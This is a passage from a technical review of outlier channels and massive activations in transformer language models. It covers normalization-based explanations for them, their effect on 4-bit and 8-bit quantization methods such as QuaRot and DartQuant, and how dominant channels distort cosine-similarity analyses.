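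The feed-forward block mattered less. With the older GeLU design, which has no separate gate projection, the peak was still 3,369. Replacing the feed-forward blocks with single linear layers lowered it to 688, and replacing them with more attention layers lowered it to 637. Such a model has no quadratic amplifier, but it can still build up large values over many blocks.

### By-product or rescaling

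Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations and attention sinks occur together mainly because the standard architecture applies RMSNorm before each block. Models trained with this design use massive activations to form sinks, but models with other normalizations form sinks in other ways. In this view, removing massive activations should do no harm if the rest of the design is sound.

Qiu and colleagues argue that extreme values have a function, which is to set the scale of all the other channels through RMSNorm. Let $r$ be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the whole hidden state, and let $\epsilon$ be the learned scale of its channel relative to the largest scale, $\gamma_{\max}$. Then

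$$\operatorname{RMS}(\operatorname{RMSNorm}(h)) \le \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2 r^2}$$

For a very small $\epsilon$, raising $r$ from 0.6 to 0.99 lowers this limit from 0.80 to 0.14 times $\gamma_{\max}$. If all the other channels have the same learned scale, the two sides are equal, so a larger outlier makes the block's input itself smaller.

A nearly constant outlier could also be useful because it lets RMSNorm preserve differences in length between tokens. If the outlier has magnitude $c$ and the rest of the hidden state has length $R$, RMSNorm with learned scales of 1 rescales the rest to length $\sqrt d\,R/\sqrt{c^2+R^2}$. This is roughly proportional to $R$ when $c$ is much larger than $R$. Without the outlier, the length is always $\sqrt d$.

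The learned scales in a trained model support this account. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, channel 304 was an outlier dimension. Its learned scale was as low as 0.004, while most others were near 1. The channel's large value therefore affects the normalization divisor but contributes little to the next matrix's input. Qiu and colleagues compare this with attention sinks, which receive large attention weights but have value vectors with small norms.

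The experiments trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. The table shows the main results. PreAffine multiplies each channel by a learned factor just before RMSNorm, so the outlier can form inside the normalization instead of in the residual stream. GatedNorm multiplies the output of RMSNorm by a small gate that depends on that output.

| Model | Peak | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
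| Ordinary attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary attention, values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary attention, values clipped at 100 or 10 | – | Diverged |
| Ordinary attention, DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, DynamicTanh | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention, DynamicTanh with its own gate | 53 | 1.969 |
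| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping at 10 made the ordinary model diverge but raised the gated model's loss by only 0.003. Most of the instability therefore came from losing the null output in attention. The other differences between clipped and unclipped models are also only a few thousandths, and it would take repeated runs to tell how many are due to chance. GatedNorm's benefit is clearer at larger scale. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, adding it to gated attention raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8.

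Another test replaced SiLU with a sigmoid in the feed-forward blocks, which limits how large their outputs can get. Without gates, this lowered the peak from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss from 1.964 to 1.975. With gated attention and GatedNorm, the loss was slightly lower with the sigmoid (1.948) than with SiLU (1.951). This is expected under the rescaling account, since a function that produces fewer outliers should be a disadvantage only while the model relies on them.

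The two accounts conflict most directly over DynamicTanh without a gate. It did not hurt the 7-billion-parameter model but raised the loss of the 2-billion-parameter one by 0.25. The learning rates may explain much of the difference. Sun and colleagues trained all their normalization variants at a peak rate of $3\times10^{-4}$. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at $4.3\times10^{-3}$, about 14 times higher, and DynamicTanh converged only at $5\times10^{-4}$, the lowest rate they tried. They did not report a baseline at that rate, so some of the 0.25 could come from the lower learning rate rather than the missing normalization.

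Both results would make sense if rescaling mainly allows faster training. In the conference talk *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu describes rescaling as crucial for stable optimization. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that a model can't predict text well without outliers. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why rescaling is necessary for effective training.

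Sandwich normalization gave the best perplexity in its table without any gate, which appears to favour the by-product account. But it keeps RMSNorm at the block input, where rescaling depends on the outlier's share of the vector's length, not its absolute size. An outlier of 520 could have as much effect as one of 3,818 if the other channels were also smaller, and Sun and colleagues did not report the size of those channels.

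Sun and colleagues study massive activations at a few tokens, while Qiu and colleagues' new evidence mostly concerns outlier dimensions, which they call "residual sinks". Both groups agree that these large values act through normalization, and that a gate computed from the current hidden state can replace much of their function without harming predictions.

### Models with other residual connections

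Ji and colleagues trained transformers without residual connections, so each block's output replaces the hidden state. Their models kept nearly Gaussian activations through 24 layers but performed slightly worse at full precision. To get this result, they also used orthogonal initial weights, an optimizer that treats each matrix as a whole, and depth-dependent scaling of the attention scores.

This result fits the null-output explanation. Without a residual connection, an attention block that outputs nothing erases the token's state instead of preserving it, so a null output is far less useful. Scaling the scores also discourages sinks directly, by keeping softmax from putting nearly all its weight on one token, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of residual addition on the tails.

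Vemula tested a different explanation, that massive activations arise because the residual stream has to serve both as working memory and as the source of the final prediction. Vemula's architecture has a scratch stream, which blocks can write to and erase from, and a commitment stream, which only accumulates. By the end of training, the model predicts from the commitment stream alone. If the double role were the cause, the commitment stream should stay free of massive activations.

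It did not. The table shows the 290-million-parameter models, all with perplexities between 55.4 and 57.7. The fixed-channel ratio again compares the largest channel with the median one. The last column compares the top channel's magnitude at the first token with its average over all tokens.

| Model and stream | Fixed-channel ratio | First token relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
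| Standard with query-key normalization | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two streams, commitment stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Two streams, stronger pressure for sparse commitments | 6.3 | 4.69 |

Vemula concludes that massive activations are probably functional, because they reappear wherever the model reads out its answer, but the evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. The commitment stream receives its content from the scratch stream through a map that starts as the identity, and channel 22 is the largest in both streams, so the extreme values may have been copied. Both models also use ordinary softmax attention, so the null-output explanation predicts that the extremes will persist. Query-key normalization removed the concentration on the first token at about the same perplexity, which is hard to reconcile with that concentration being strictly necessary.

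Attention residuals add a second softmax. Each layer takes a weighted average of all the earlier blocks' outputs, with weights that sum to one, instead of summing them with equal weight. This creates another place where a model might need a null output, by the same argument as for ordinary attention.

Luo and colleagues converted existing models to this design and trained them further. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, kurtosis rose from about 3 to between 50 and 70 in most layers, and the attention sink at the first token became stronger. They reported a largest value below 5 in the original model, but Mao and colleagues found massive activations in the same model, so Luo and colleagues' figures probably don't describe the raw residual stream.

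Luo and colleagues then replaced softmax with softmax-1, first in ordinary attention only and then in the second softmax as well. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average kurtosis fell from 91.7 to 3.08 with the first change and to 3.03 with both. The largest value fell from 84.4 to 13.8 and then to 12.5. Although the second softmax caused the outliers, allowing a null output in ordinary attention was enough to remove nearly all of them. The second change mattered more in Phi-4, where the largest value fell from 38.0 to 18.7 with the first change and to 9.1 with both.

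## Quantization trials

Most released models still have extreme activations, so engineers who want to run them with few bits have to deal with the extremes after training. Quantization replaces each value with the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$. With $b$ bits per value and levels placed symmetrically around zero, *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* gives the step as

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|X|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad Q(x) = \Delta\cdot\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right)$$

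The largest value therefore sets the step size for every value quantized with it. LLaMA2-7B's largest massive activation is 2,622, which gives an 8-bit step of 2,622/127, or about 20.6. Every value below about 10.3 in magnitude rounds to zero, leaving only about 100 nonzero values of the roughly 40,000 in a short sentence. With 4 bits the step is about 375, and only the four massive activations are nonzero.

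This calculation exaggerates the problem because it applies a single quantization step size to the whole residual stream. Deployed systems usually keep the residual stream in 16 bits and mostly quantize the inputs of matrix multiplications, where low-precision arithmetic saves the most time.

### Normalized and unnormalized inputs

In a Llama layer, the query, key, value, gate and up projections all take their input from RMSNorm. RMSNorm reduces the value of 2,622 to about 56 before applying its learned scales. If all tokens then shared one quantization step, it would be 0.44 at 8 bits, which is coarse but usable for ordinary values near 1. At 4 bits the step would be 8, and those ordinary values would all round to zero.

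No normalization limits the input of the down-projection, which is the product of the gate and up projections. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* recorded the inputs of four matrix multiplications in each layer of LLaMA2-7B, on one 128-token sample. Outlier dimensions appeared mainly in the normalized inputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Massive values appeared almost only in the down-projection inputs, where they exceeded 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers.

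Those two layers contain the step-up and step-down blocks, which compute the spike and its cancellation from these values.

The paper then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits and measured the squared error in each multiplication's output. Across all but four multiplications, the error correlated at over 0.97 with the variance of the channel norms. Two of the four exceptions were the down-projections in the second and second-to-last layers. Their error was lower than expected from the channel norms because the massive values affected only a few tokens.

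### How many values share a step

A system can limit the damage by using a separate quantization step for each smaller group of values. The invented table from the start, with eight tokens and five channels, shows the effect at 4 bits.

| Values that share a step | Step size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole table | 286 | Only the 2000 remains |
| Each token | 286 for "The", 2.7 to 3.0 for the others | In the other tokens, values of size 1 become zero, and values of size 2, 3 and 4 all become one step |
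| Each channel | 286 for channel 2, 3.0 for channel 1, 0.3 to 0.6 for the rest | Only channel 2 loses its ordinary values |

A step per token confines the damage from the massive activation to "The", but it doesn't help with the outlier dimension in channel 1, which is large at every token. The place-name feature at "Paris" falls from 5.0 to 3.8. A step per channel would solve this problem, but it doesn't fit the way hardware multiplies matrices. Suppose token $t$ has step $s_t$ and output channel $k$ of the weights has step $r_k$. With $q$ and $p$ for the rounded whole numbers, the output is

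$$y_{tk} = \sum_j x_{tj}w_{jk} \approx s_t\,r_k\sum_j q_{tj}\,p_{jk}$$

The hardware can sum whole numbers and multiply by the two steps once at the end. If each input channel $j$ had its own step, the hardware would need to rescale every term before summing. This is why outlier dimensions remain a problem even when each token has its own step.

Newer hardware supports a compromise in which each small block of values has its own scale. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format NVFP4, a block contains 16 values, and each value can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6 times the block's scale. If the largest magnitude in a block is 60, the scale is 10 and every value in the block with a magnitude below 2.5 becomes zero. Other blocks are unaffected.

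### Keeping or rescaling the large channels

LLM.int8(), the 2022 method of Dettmers and colleagues, assumes that outliers occupy a few fixed channels. It splits the sum over $j$ into two parts, multiplying the outlier channels in 16 bits and all the others in 8. With six outlier channels out of about 4,000, nearly all the arithmetic stays in 8 bits. But the hardware has to handle two formats in one multiplication. In *DartQuant*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that such mixed-precision methods are complex and hinder speed.

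SmoothQuant, also from 2022, keeps all channels in low precision but moves part of each channel's scale into the weights. It divides input channel $j$ by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, so the exact product doesn't change. The usual choice is

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{\max|X_j|}{\max|W_j|}}$$

after which both maxima equal $\sqrt{\max|X_j|\cdot\max|W_j|}$. Take an outlier channel that reaches 50 and an ordinary one that reaches 2, both with weights of at most 0.5. The factors are 10 and 2, so the channels' maxima become 5 and 1. The outlier is now 5 times as large as the ordinary channel instead of 25 times. But the weights, which were equal, now differ by a factor of 5 as well.

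Eight-bit weights can tolerate this, but 4-bit weights often can't. The method also handles a single massive activation poorly, because that activation determines $s_j$ for its whole channel, and dividing by $s_j$ then shrinks the channel's ordinary values at every other token.

### Spreading a spike over all channels

QuaRot, published in 2024, rotates the activations so that no channel stands out. For an orthogonal matrix $R$,

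$$XW = (XR)(R^{\top}W)$$

so the rotation changes nothing until the rounding begins. QuaRot uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. Suppose a normalized input has six outlier channels at 40 among 4,096, and the other values have a standard deviation of 1. Without rotation, the 4-bit step is 5.7 and nearly all the ordinary values become zero. After rotation, the outliers add at most $6 \times 40/64 = 3.75$ to any channel, so the largest value is under 8 and the step is about 1.

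Rotation helps much less with a massive activation. It turns a spike of 2,622 into a value of about +41 or −41 in each of the 4,096 channels. This lowers the 8-bit step from 20.6 to 0.32, which preserves some of the detail in ordinary values of about 0.2. With 4 bits, the step is still 5.9, so rounding removes the small remainder that each channel contains in addition to its share of the spike.

Rotation can even increase the rounding error. Suppose a token has spikes of 2,622 and 1,547, and its other values have a standard deviation of 0.3. Without rotation, 4-bit rounding sets all the small values to zero and changes the second spike by 49, for a total squared error of about 2,700. After rotation, half the channels are near ±65 and half are near ±17. The rounding step is 9.3, so the values near ±17 round to ±18.6. This error of about 1.8 occurs in 2,048 channels, and the total squared error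 rises to about 7,100.

*Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* found this effect in LLaMA2-7B. In the two down-projections with massive values, the error was higher after rotation than without it, although rotation lowered the error elsewhere. The paper proposes applying the SmoothQuant factors first and rotating afterwards. If the spikes occupy a set $O$ of channels, their largest combined contribution to a rotated channel changes as follows:

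$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i\in O}|o_i| \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{i\in O}\sqrt{\frac{|o_i|\cdot\max|W_i|}{d}}$$

If the largest weight were 0.5, for example, a lone spike of 2,622 would contribute 0.57 instead of 41. The combination gave the lowest error in most layers, but the paper recommends it only for down-projections. The paper measured the error of single multiplications on one text sample, not the accuracy of the whole model.

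### Choosing the rotation

A random rotation makes the channels roughly Gaussian, but other rotations might do better. SpinQuant, also from 2024, trains the rotation to reduce the quantized model's prediction error. KurTail, from 2025, trains it to lower kurtosis.

Shao and colleagues looked for a cheaper objective that doesn't depend on the model's predictions. Variance is useless for this purpose because a rotation preserves each token's length and therefore its average squared value. Kurtosis does change, but a random rotation has already brought it close to 3, and they found that optimizing it further was slow. Their own objective, which they call Whip, is

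$$\text{Whip}(x) = \sum_j e^{-|x_j|}$$

Minimizing this objective pushes small values away from zero. Since the vector's norm is fixed, the large values have to shrink, and the distribution becomes more uniform. Among 4,096 Gaussian values with variance 1, the largest magnitude is typically about 3.8. A uniform distribution with the same mean and variance has a maximum magnitude of about 1.73, so the quantization step can be less than half as large.

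Shao and colleagues compared the Whip objective with kurtosis within their own method. Whip reduced the rounding error quickly, while kurtosis barely changed it. This shows that kurtosis is a weak guide once the extremes are gone. It doesn't show that KurTail itself works badly, because the comparison used kurtosis in a different method.

A system can merge most of these rotations into the weights in advance. But it has to rotate the down-projection's input during inference, because the preceding nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. That input contains LLaMA2-7B's largest unnormalized values.

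Precomputed prefix tokens are designed for spikes that occur at the first token or first delimiter. The system puts a short fixed prefix before every text, computes the prefix's keys and values once in high precision, and reuses them. If the spikes stay in the prefix, the tokens that the system quantizes have none. In Mistral-7B, a marker at the start moved the massive activations from the first period to the marker, which suggests that this can work. A prefix would not remove outlier dimensions, which affect tokens throughout the text.

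All these methods except the separate 16-bit channels are meant to make the values fit evenly spaced levels. *CODEQUANT* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the levels as well. It rotates the activations to reduce rounding error, then replaces the weights with a small set of learned values. One of these values can be close to an extreme weight without widening the gaps between the other values. The method is for mixture-of-experts models, where small rounding errors could send a token to the wrong expert, so its training objective is also meant to preserve the choice of experts for each token.

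### Accuracy at 8 and 4 bits

Shao and colleagues compared several methods on Llama models. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks. The keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens stayed in 16 bits. Round-to-nearest rounds values without treating outliers. OSTQuant trains both rotations and scales.

| Bits for weights / activations | Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
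|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 16 | None | 61.2% | 69.5% | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| 4 / 8 | Round-to-nearest | 59.4% | 67.8% | 63.0% | 67.2% |
| 4 / 8 | SmoothQuant | 31.0% | 38.4% | 31.9% | 34.0% |
| 4 / 8 | QuaRot | 59.9% | 69.1% | 64.9% | 70.8% |
| 4 / 8 | DartQuant | 60.2% | 69.3% | 65.6% | 71.8% |
| 4 / 4 | Round-to-nearest | 31.4% | 29.1% | 30.5% | 31.0% |
| 4 / 4 | QuaRot | 57.9% | 67.9% | 58.2% | 62.3% |
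| 4 / 4 | SpinQuant | 57.9% | 68.6% | 62.3% | 66.1% |
| 4 / 4 | OSTQuant | 57.9% | 68.3% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| 4 / 4 | DartQuant | 58.1% | 69.0% | 62.8% | 69.4% |

Rounding activations to 8 bits, with a separate step size for each token, lowers scores by only 1.7 to 5.5 points even when outliers are left untreated, and the 4-bit weights probably cause part of that loss. At 4 bits, the same rounding reduces every model to about the level of guessing, while the best rotations limit the loss to between 0.5 and 3.3 points. Storing the keys and values in 4 bits as well lowers DartQuant's scores by at most another 0.8 points.

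With 4-bit weights, SmoothQuant does far worse than untreated rounding, as expected, because it makes the weights harder to round. When both weights and activations use 8 bits, all the methods perform similarly.

The differences between trained rotations are small for Llama 2 7B and larger for Llama 3 70B. Some of the small differences may be noise, because *Advancing Model Refinement* reports in a correction notice that repeated 4-bit quantizations of the same model differed by up to several points on its benchmarks. The difference in compute is clearer, as DartQuant took 0.9 GPU-hours to choose rotations for a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with about 43 for SpinQuant.

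Training a rotation on the model's predictions can also overfit it to the training text. Llama 2 7B's perplexity on the Penn Treebank corpus was 38.2 when the rotation's training text came from that corpus and 45.1 when it came from Wikipedia. With DartQuant, the perplexity was between 42.6 and 43.0 whichever text it used.

### Training in 4 bits

Quantization during training is harder because the activations keep changing. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked outliers through quantized training runs in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*. They compared Qwen models, which use softmax attention, with several models that use linear attention or related designs.

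Dong and colleagues compared trained models and found that kurtosis stayed below 10 in the linear attention models but often exceeded 30 in Qwen2.5, especially in the attention projections. The pattern was less clear in training runs. The weights of Qwen3-1.7B reached an excess kurtosis above 2, compared with about 1.1 for the linear attention model GLA-1.3B, but the kurtosis of activations was similarly unstable in both. The model families also differ in more than attention, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational.

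Low kurtosis in a whole matrix also doesn't guarantee that its blocks are easy to round. Dong and colleagues computed kurtosis over blocks of 16 by 16 values and found large local spikes in every design. In a calculated example, adding one value of 20 to a million standard Gaussian values raises their kurtosis only from 3 to about 3.16. But about 60% of the other values in the NVFP4 block that contains it become zero, compared with about 7% in a typical Gaussian block. In measurements, 6.5% to 8.5% of weights and roughly 5% to 20% of activations became zero.

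Linear attention also has extreme values. In GLA, a gate determines how much of the earlier text to keep. The gate's input must be strongly negative to erase almost all of the stored text, and positive to keep it. Dong and colleagues observed magnitudes as high as 350 in this gate's projection.

Early in training, the outliers moved from channel to channel, and later they settled in a few "hot" channels. About 5% to 8% of the channels accounted for over 60% of the rounding error. Dong and colleagues therefore corrected the errors in these channels during training. If rounding changes weights $W$ and inputs $X$ by $\Delta W$ and $\Delta X$, the rounded product is

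$$(W+\Delta W)^{\top}(X+\Delta X) = W^{\top}X + W^{\top}\Delta X + \Delta W^{\top}X + \Delta W^{\top}\Delta X$$

The correction subtracts the errors that involve only one rounding, leaving an error of size $\Delta W^{\top}\Delta X$. For example, if a weight of 1 becomes 1.1 and an input of 10 becomes 11, the product is 12.1 instead of 10. The corrected product is 9.9. In practice the correction is less exact, because the system computes it in 4 bits too.

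The main test trained GLA-1.3B on 60 billion tokens. With NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 recipe, the final loss was 0.94% higher than in 16-bit training. The full method, which also keeps some sensitive attention matrices in 16 bits, reduced the gap to 0.59% and made training 8.6% slower. Both recipes keep the last four layers in high precision. Without this, the gap was 0.91% even with the correction, so the result depends heavily on keeping part of the model out of 4-bit arithmetic.

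The accuracy comparisons are less reliable than the losses. Qwen3-1.7B scored 32.1% on average after 16-bit training, 29.7% with the standard 4-bit recipe and 38.5% with the new method. The 16-bit run was probably a poor baseline, since 4-bit arithmetic is unlikely to have improved the model by 6.4 points.

One result suggests that the size of the outliers in an input doesn't determine how much rounding harms the model. In Qwen3-1.7B, the value projection had a sensitivity score of 0.143, compared with 0.025 for the key and 0.022 for the query projection. All three take the same hidden state as input, outliers included, so the difference must come from their weights or from what the model does with their outputs.

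### Does kurtosis predict the damage?

If outliers are what makes quantization fail, models with fewer outliers should lose less accuracy. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *BEYOND OUTLIERS*, tested this with six optimizers and found that neither kurtosis nor the ratio of the largest to the typical magnitude predicted accuracy after quantization. (The abstract calls the second measure "max-to-mean", but the main text uses the median.)

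The researchers trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For each size, they took a checkpoint from every optimizer at the same validation loss, so the models were about equally good before quantization. They then rounded the weights and inputs of every linear layer to 4 bits, with no rotation or other treatment. In a separate experiment, they used 4-bit rounding throughout training. The 16-bit column in the table shows each optimizer's best model, not the equal-loss checkpoint.

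| Optimizer | 760M, 16-bit | 760M, rounded after training | 760M, trained in 4 bits | 1.5B, rounded after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 63.9% | 59.2% | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| Muon | 64.6% | 50.0% | 62.3% | 47.8% |
| PSGD | 61.5% | 52.1% | 60.5% | – |
| Scion | 63.8% | 53.7% | 62.3% | – |
| Shampoo | 63.1% | 59.3% | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| SOAP | 62.3% | 46.2% | 61.8% | – |

Models trained with Muon had the lowest max-to-median ratio, yet at 1.5 billion parameters they lost by far the most accuracy when quantized. Those trained with Shampoo had the highest ratio and kept the most accuracy at every size above 125 million parameters. The ratio therefore failed to predict how well models would keep their accuracy. Shampoo's advantage is less certain, because it practically tied with AdamW at 760 million parameters, and at 500 million its quantized model had the best accuracy but also the worst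 test loss.

The test is limited because both outlier measures in the correlation came from the output of the last block, not from each input that was rounded. The correlation also rests on very few points, since there is only one model per optimizer. The models follow the design of OLMo-2, and Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, so the results may mostly concern milder outliers. Still, Muon and Shampoo rank in the opposite order to the one the simple outlier account predicts.

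It also seems to contradict Park and colleagues' outlier-free pretraining, since *Advancing Model Refinement* describes their Muon models as losing less accuracy at 4 bits. Park and colleagues used a different training recipe and different models, so both results could be correct. *Advancing Model Refinement* originally reported that fine-tuning with Muon made models easier to quantize. According to its correction notice, however, the software had used AdamW in both groups, so neither that result nor the small kurtosis differences mentioned earlier is evidence about Muon.

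### How errors grow between layers

Vlassis and colleagues explain their result by separating the error that a layer adds from the error it inherits. Let $h_\ell$ be the output of layer $\ell$ in the original model and $\Delta h_\ell$ the amount by which the quantized model's output differs. They define the relative squared error as

$$R_\ell = \frac{\|\Delta h_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2} = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell$$

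$A_\ell$ comes from errors that were already in the layer's input, $B_\ell$ from the layer's own rounding, and $C_\ell$ from the overlap between the two, which can be negative. The gain $G_\ell = A_\ell/R_{\ell-1}$ measures whether the layer makes the inherited error larger or smaller relative to the signal. For a linear layer with weights $W$, if one ignores the small effect of rounding $W$ on the gain, it is

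$$G_\ell \approx \frac{\|W\Delta h_{\ell-1}\|^2/\|\Delta h_{\ell-1}\|^2}{\|Wh_{\ell-1}\|^2/\|h_{\ell-1}\|^2}$$

The numerator measures how much the matrix stretches the error, and the denominator measures how much it stretches the signal. Suppose $W$ doubles the first channel and leaves the second unchanged. If the signal is $(0, 10)$ and the error is $(1, 0)$, the relative squared error grows from 0.01 to 0.04, so the gain is 4. If the signal were in the first channel and the error in the second, the gain would be 1/4.

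Small differences in gain compound over many layers. Without the overlap term, the error after layer $\ell$ is $R_\ell = G_\ell R_{\ell-1} + B_\ell$, where $G_\ell$ is the layer's gain and $B_\ell$ is the rounding error it adds. If ten layers each add 0.001 with a gain of 1, the final error is 0.01. If each layer adds only a quarter as much but has a gain of 1.5, the final error is 0.028, almost three times as large.

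Vlassis and colleagues found roughly this. In the 760-million-parameter models, inherited error made up most of $R_\ell$ in nearly all layers. Linear layers trained with Muon had the highest gain, and those trained with AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. One possible reason, which they didn't test, is that Muon gives each update nearly equal singular values. If the resulting weight matrices stretch all directions more evenly, they can't amplify the signal as much relative to the error.

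The error at the network's output, $R_L$, correlated strongly with accuracy. This is not very surprising, since $R_L$ directly measures how much the quantized model differs from the original. Computing $R_L$ requires quantizing the model first, so it can't be used to predict accuracy beforehand.

The theory helps reconcile this study with the success of rotation. Rotating a trained model leaves each layer's function unchanged, so removing outliers mainly lowers the new error $B_\ell$. Switching the optimizer produces different weights and therefore different gains. Outlier measures can help compare ways to quantize one model but still fail to show which of two models will quantize better. The correlation of over 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B likewise concerns the error of single multiplications, not its growth through the network.

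Training can also adapt a model to rounding. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Muon in 4 bits scored 67.1%, 2.1 points below Muon's 16-bit score. This result isn't directly comparable with the 47.8% above, because the training method also applied a Hadamard rotation and clipped extreme values.

### Whether the outlier channel matters

When values share a quantization step size, rounding preserves the largest one best. The 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B is exactly 127 steps of about 20.6, so rounding leaves it unchanged but turns nearly all the other values into zero. A quantization failure is therefore evidence that the model needs the small values, but little evidence about whether it needs the outlier.

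The LLM.int8() results don't show whether accuracy depends on an outlier channel's exact values. Storing the channel in 16 bits makes it more precise, but also gives the other channels a smaller quantization step, and either change could account for the recovered accuracy. One could test this by storing the outlier channel in only 4 bits with its own step. If accuracy stayed high, the model would not need the exact values. Replacing the channel with its mean, as Sun and colleagues did with the massive activations in LLaMA2, would then test whether the model needs the variation at all.

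## Similarity scores, principal components and weight importance

The largest value in a group sets the rounding step for the whole group. It also dominates any sum of squares, and many tools for studying hidden states use such sums. Cosine similarity compares two tokens through a sum of products. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction with the largest sum of squares. Several compression methods use sums of squared inputs to decide which weights matter. Each tool correctly measures something narrow, but people often interpret the result too broadly.

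### Cosine similarity over a few channels

The cosine similarity of two hidden states is

$$\cos(h_s,h_t)=\sum_j \frac{h_{sj}\,h_{tj}}{\|h_s\|\,\|h_t\|}$$

Each channel contributes one term to the cosine similarity, so one can calculate how much of the average similarity comes from each channel. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite* for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They wanted to explain an earlier finding that random tokens have very similar representations in these models. Researchers call this anisotropy and measure it by the average cosine of random pairs.

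The table shows one late layer from each language model, and each of these models has 768 channels. Word2vec and GloVe are older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. For the last two columns, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the channels that contributed most and recomputed the similarities. The squared correlation between the old and new scores measures how well the remaining channels predict the original similarities.

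| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top channel | Share from top three | Squared correlation, one removed | Squared correlation, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
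| Word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The two sets of columns measure different things. Let $u = h/\|h\|$ be a hidden state scaled to length one. For two tokens drawn independently,

$$\mathbb{E}[u_s\cdot u_t]=\sum_j\left(\mathbb{E}\,u_j\right)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(u_s\cdot u_t)^2\right]=\sum_i\lambda_i^2$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\mathbb{E}[uu^{\top}]$ and add up to 1. The average cosine depends only on the channels' means. A large, perfectly steady channel would raise every score by a similar amount and leave the order of the pairs almost unchanged. For example, XLNet's channel 667 averages 180 in the last layer. If it equalled 180 on every token and the other 767 channels were independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, any two tokens would have a cosine of about 0.98, but the differences between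 pairs would still come from the other channels.

The low correlations in the table rule out this harmless case. The dominant channels also vary, so they largely determine which pairs of tokens look similar.

Outlier channels often respond to trivial properties of a token. Timkey and van Schijndel found that they are particularly sensitive to periods and to the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. We would expect this if the first token carries nearly the same massive activations in every text.

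They also set each channel to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the channels that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect on predictions. This mismatch between a channel's influence on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. It may also be smaller in newer models, since the outlier dimensions in the last layer of Pythia-12B add a good deal to the scores of frequent words.

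### What standardizing fixes

The remedy that worked best in the audit was to standardize each channel, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$z_{tj}=\frac{h_{tj}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether standardizing hidden states makes their cosine similarities agree better with human ratings of how similar two words are. They used 4,577 word pairs from four collections and represented each word by its average hidden state over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardizing improved the agreement in every layer except the early layers of BERT.

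Subtracting only the mean, without also dividing by the standard deviation, improved agreement with the ratings in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three channels have exceptionally high variance. Subtracting the mean and removing the top seven principal components still left the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa in poor agreement with the ratings. Replacing each value with its rank within the vector helped everywhere, though often less than standardizing.

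After the correction, late layers matched the ratings about as well as middle layers. Late layers therefore still contained general information about word meaning, which earlier studies had concluded was lost because a few channels masked it in the cosine similarities. The ratings test only word meaning, so they don't show that other properties survive equally well.

Standardizing a channel that contains a massive activation also shrinks the channel's ordinary values. Suppose a channel holds 2,622 on one token in 512 and has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the others. The spike raises the channel's overall standard deviation to about 116, so standardizing reduces the spread of the ordinary values to about 0.003. The spike no longer dominates, but the channel contributes almost nothing to comparisons between ordinary tokens. It would be better to compute $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ without the spike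 tokens.

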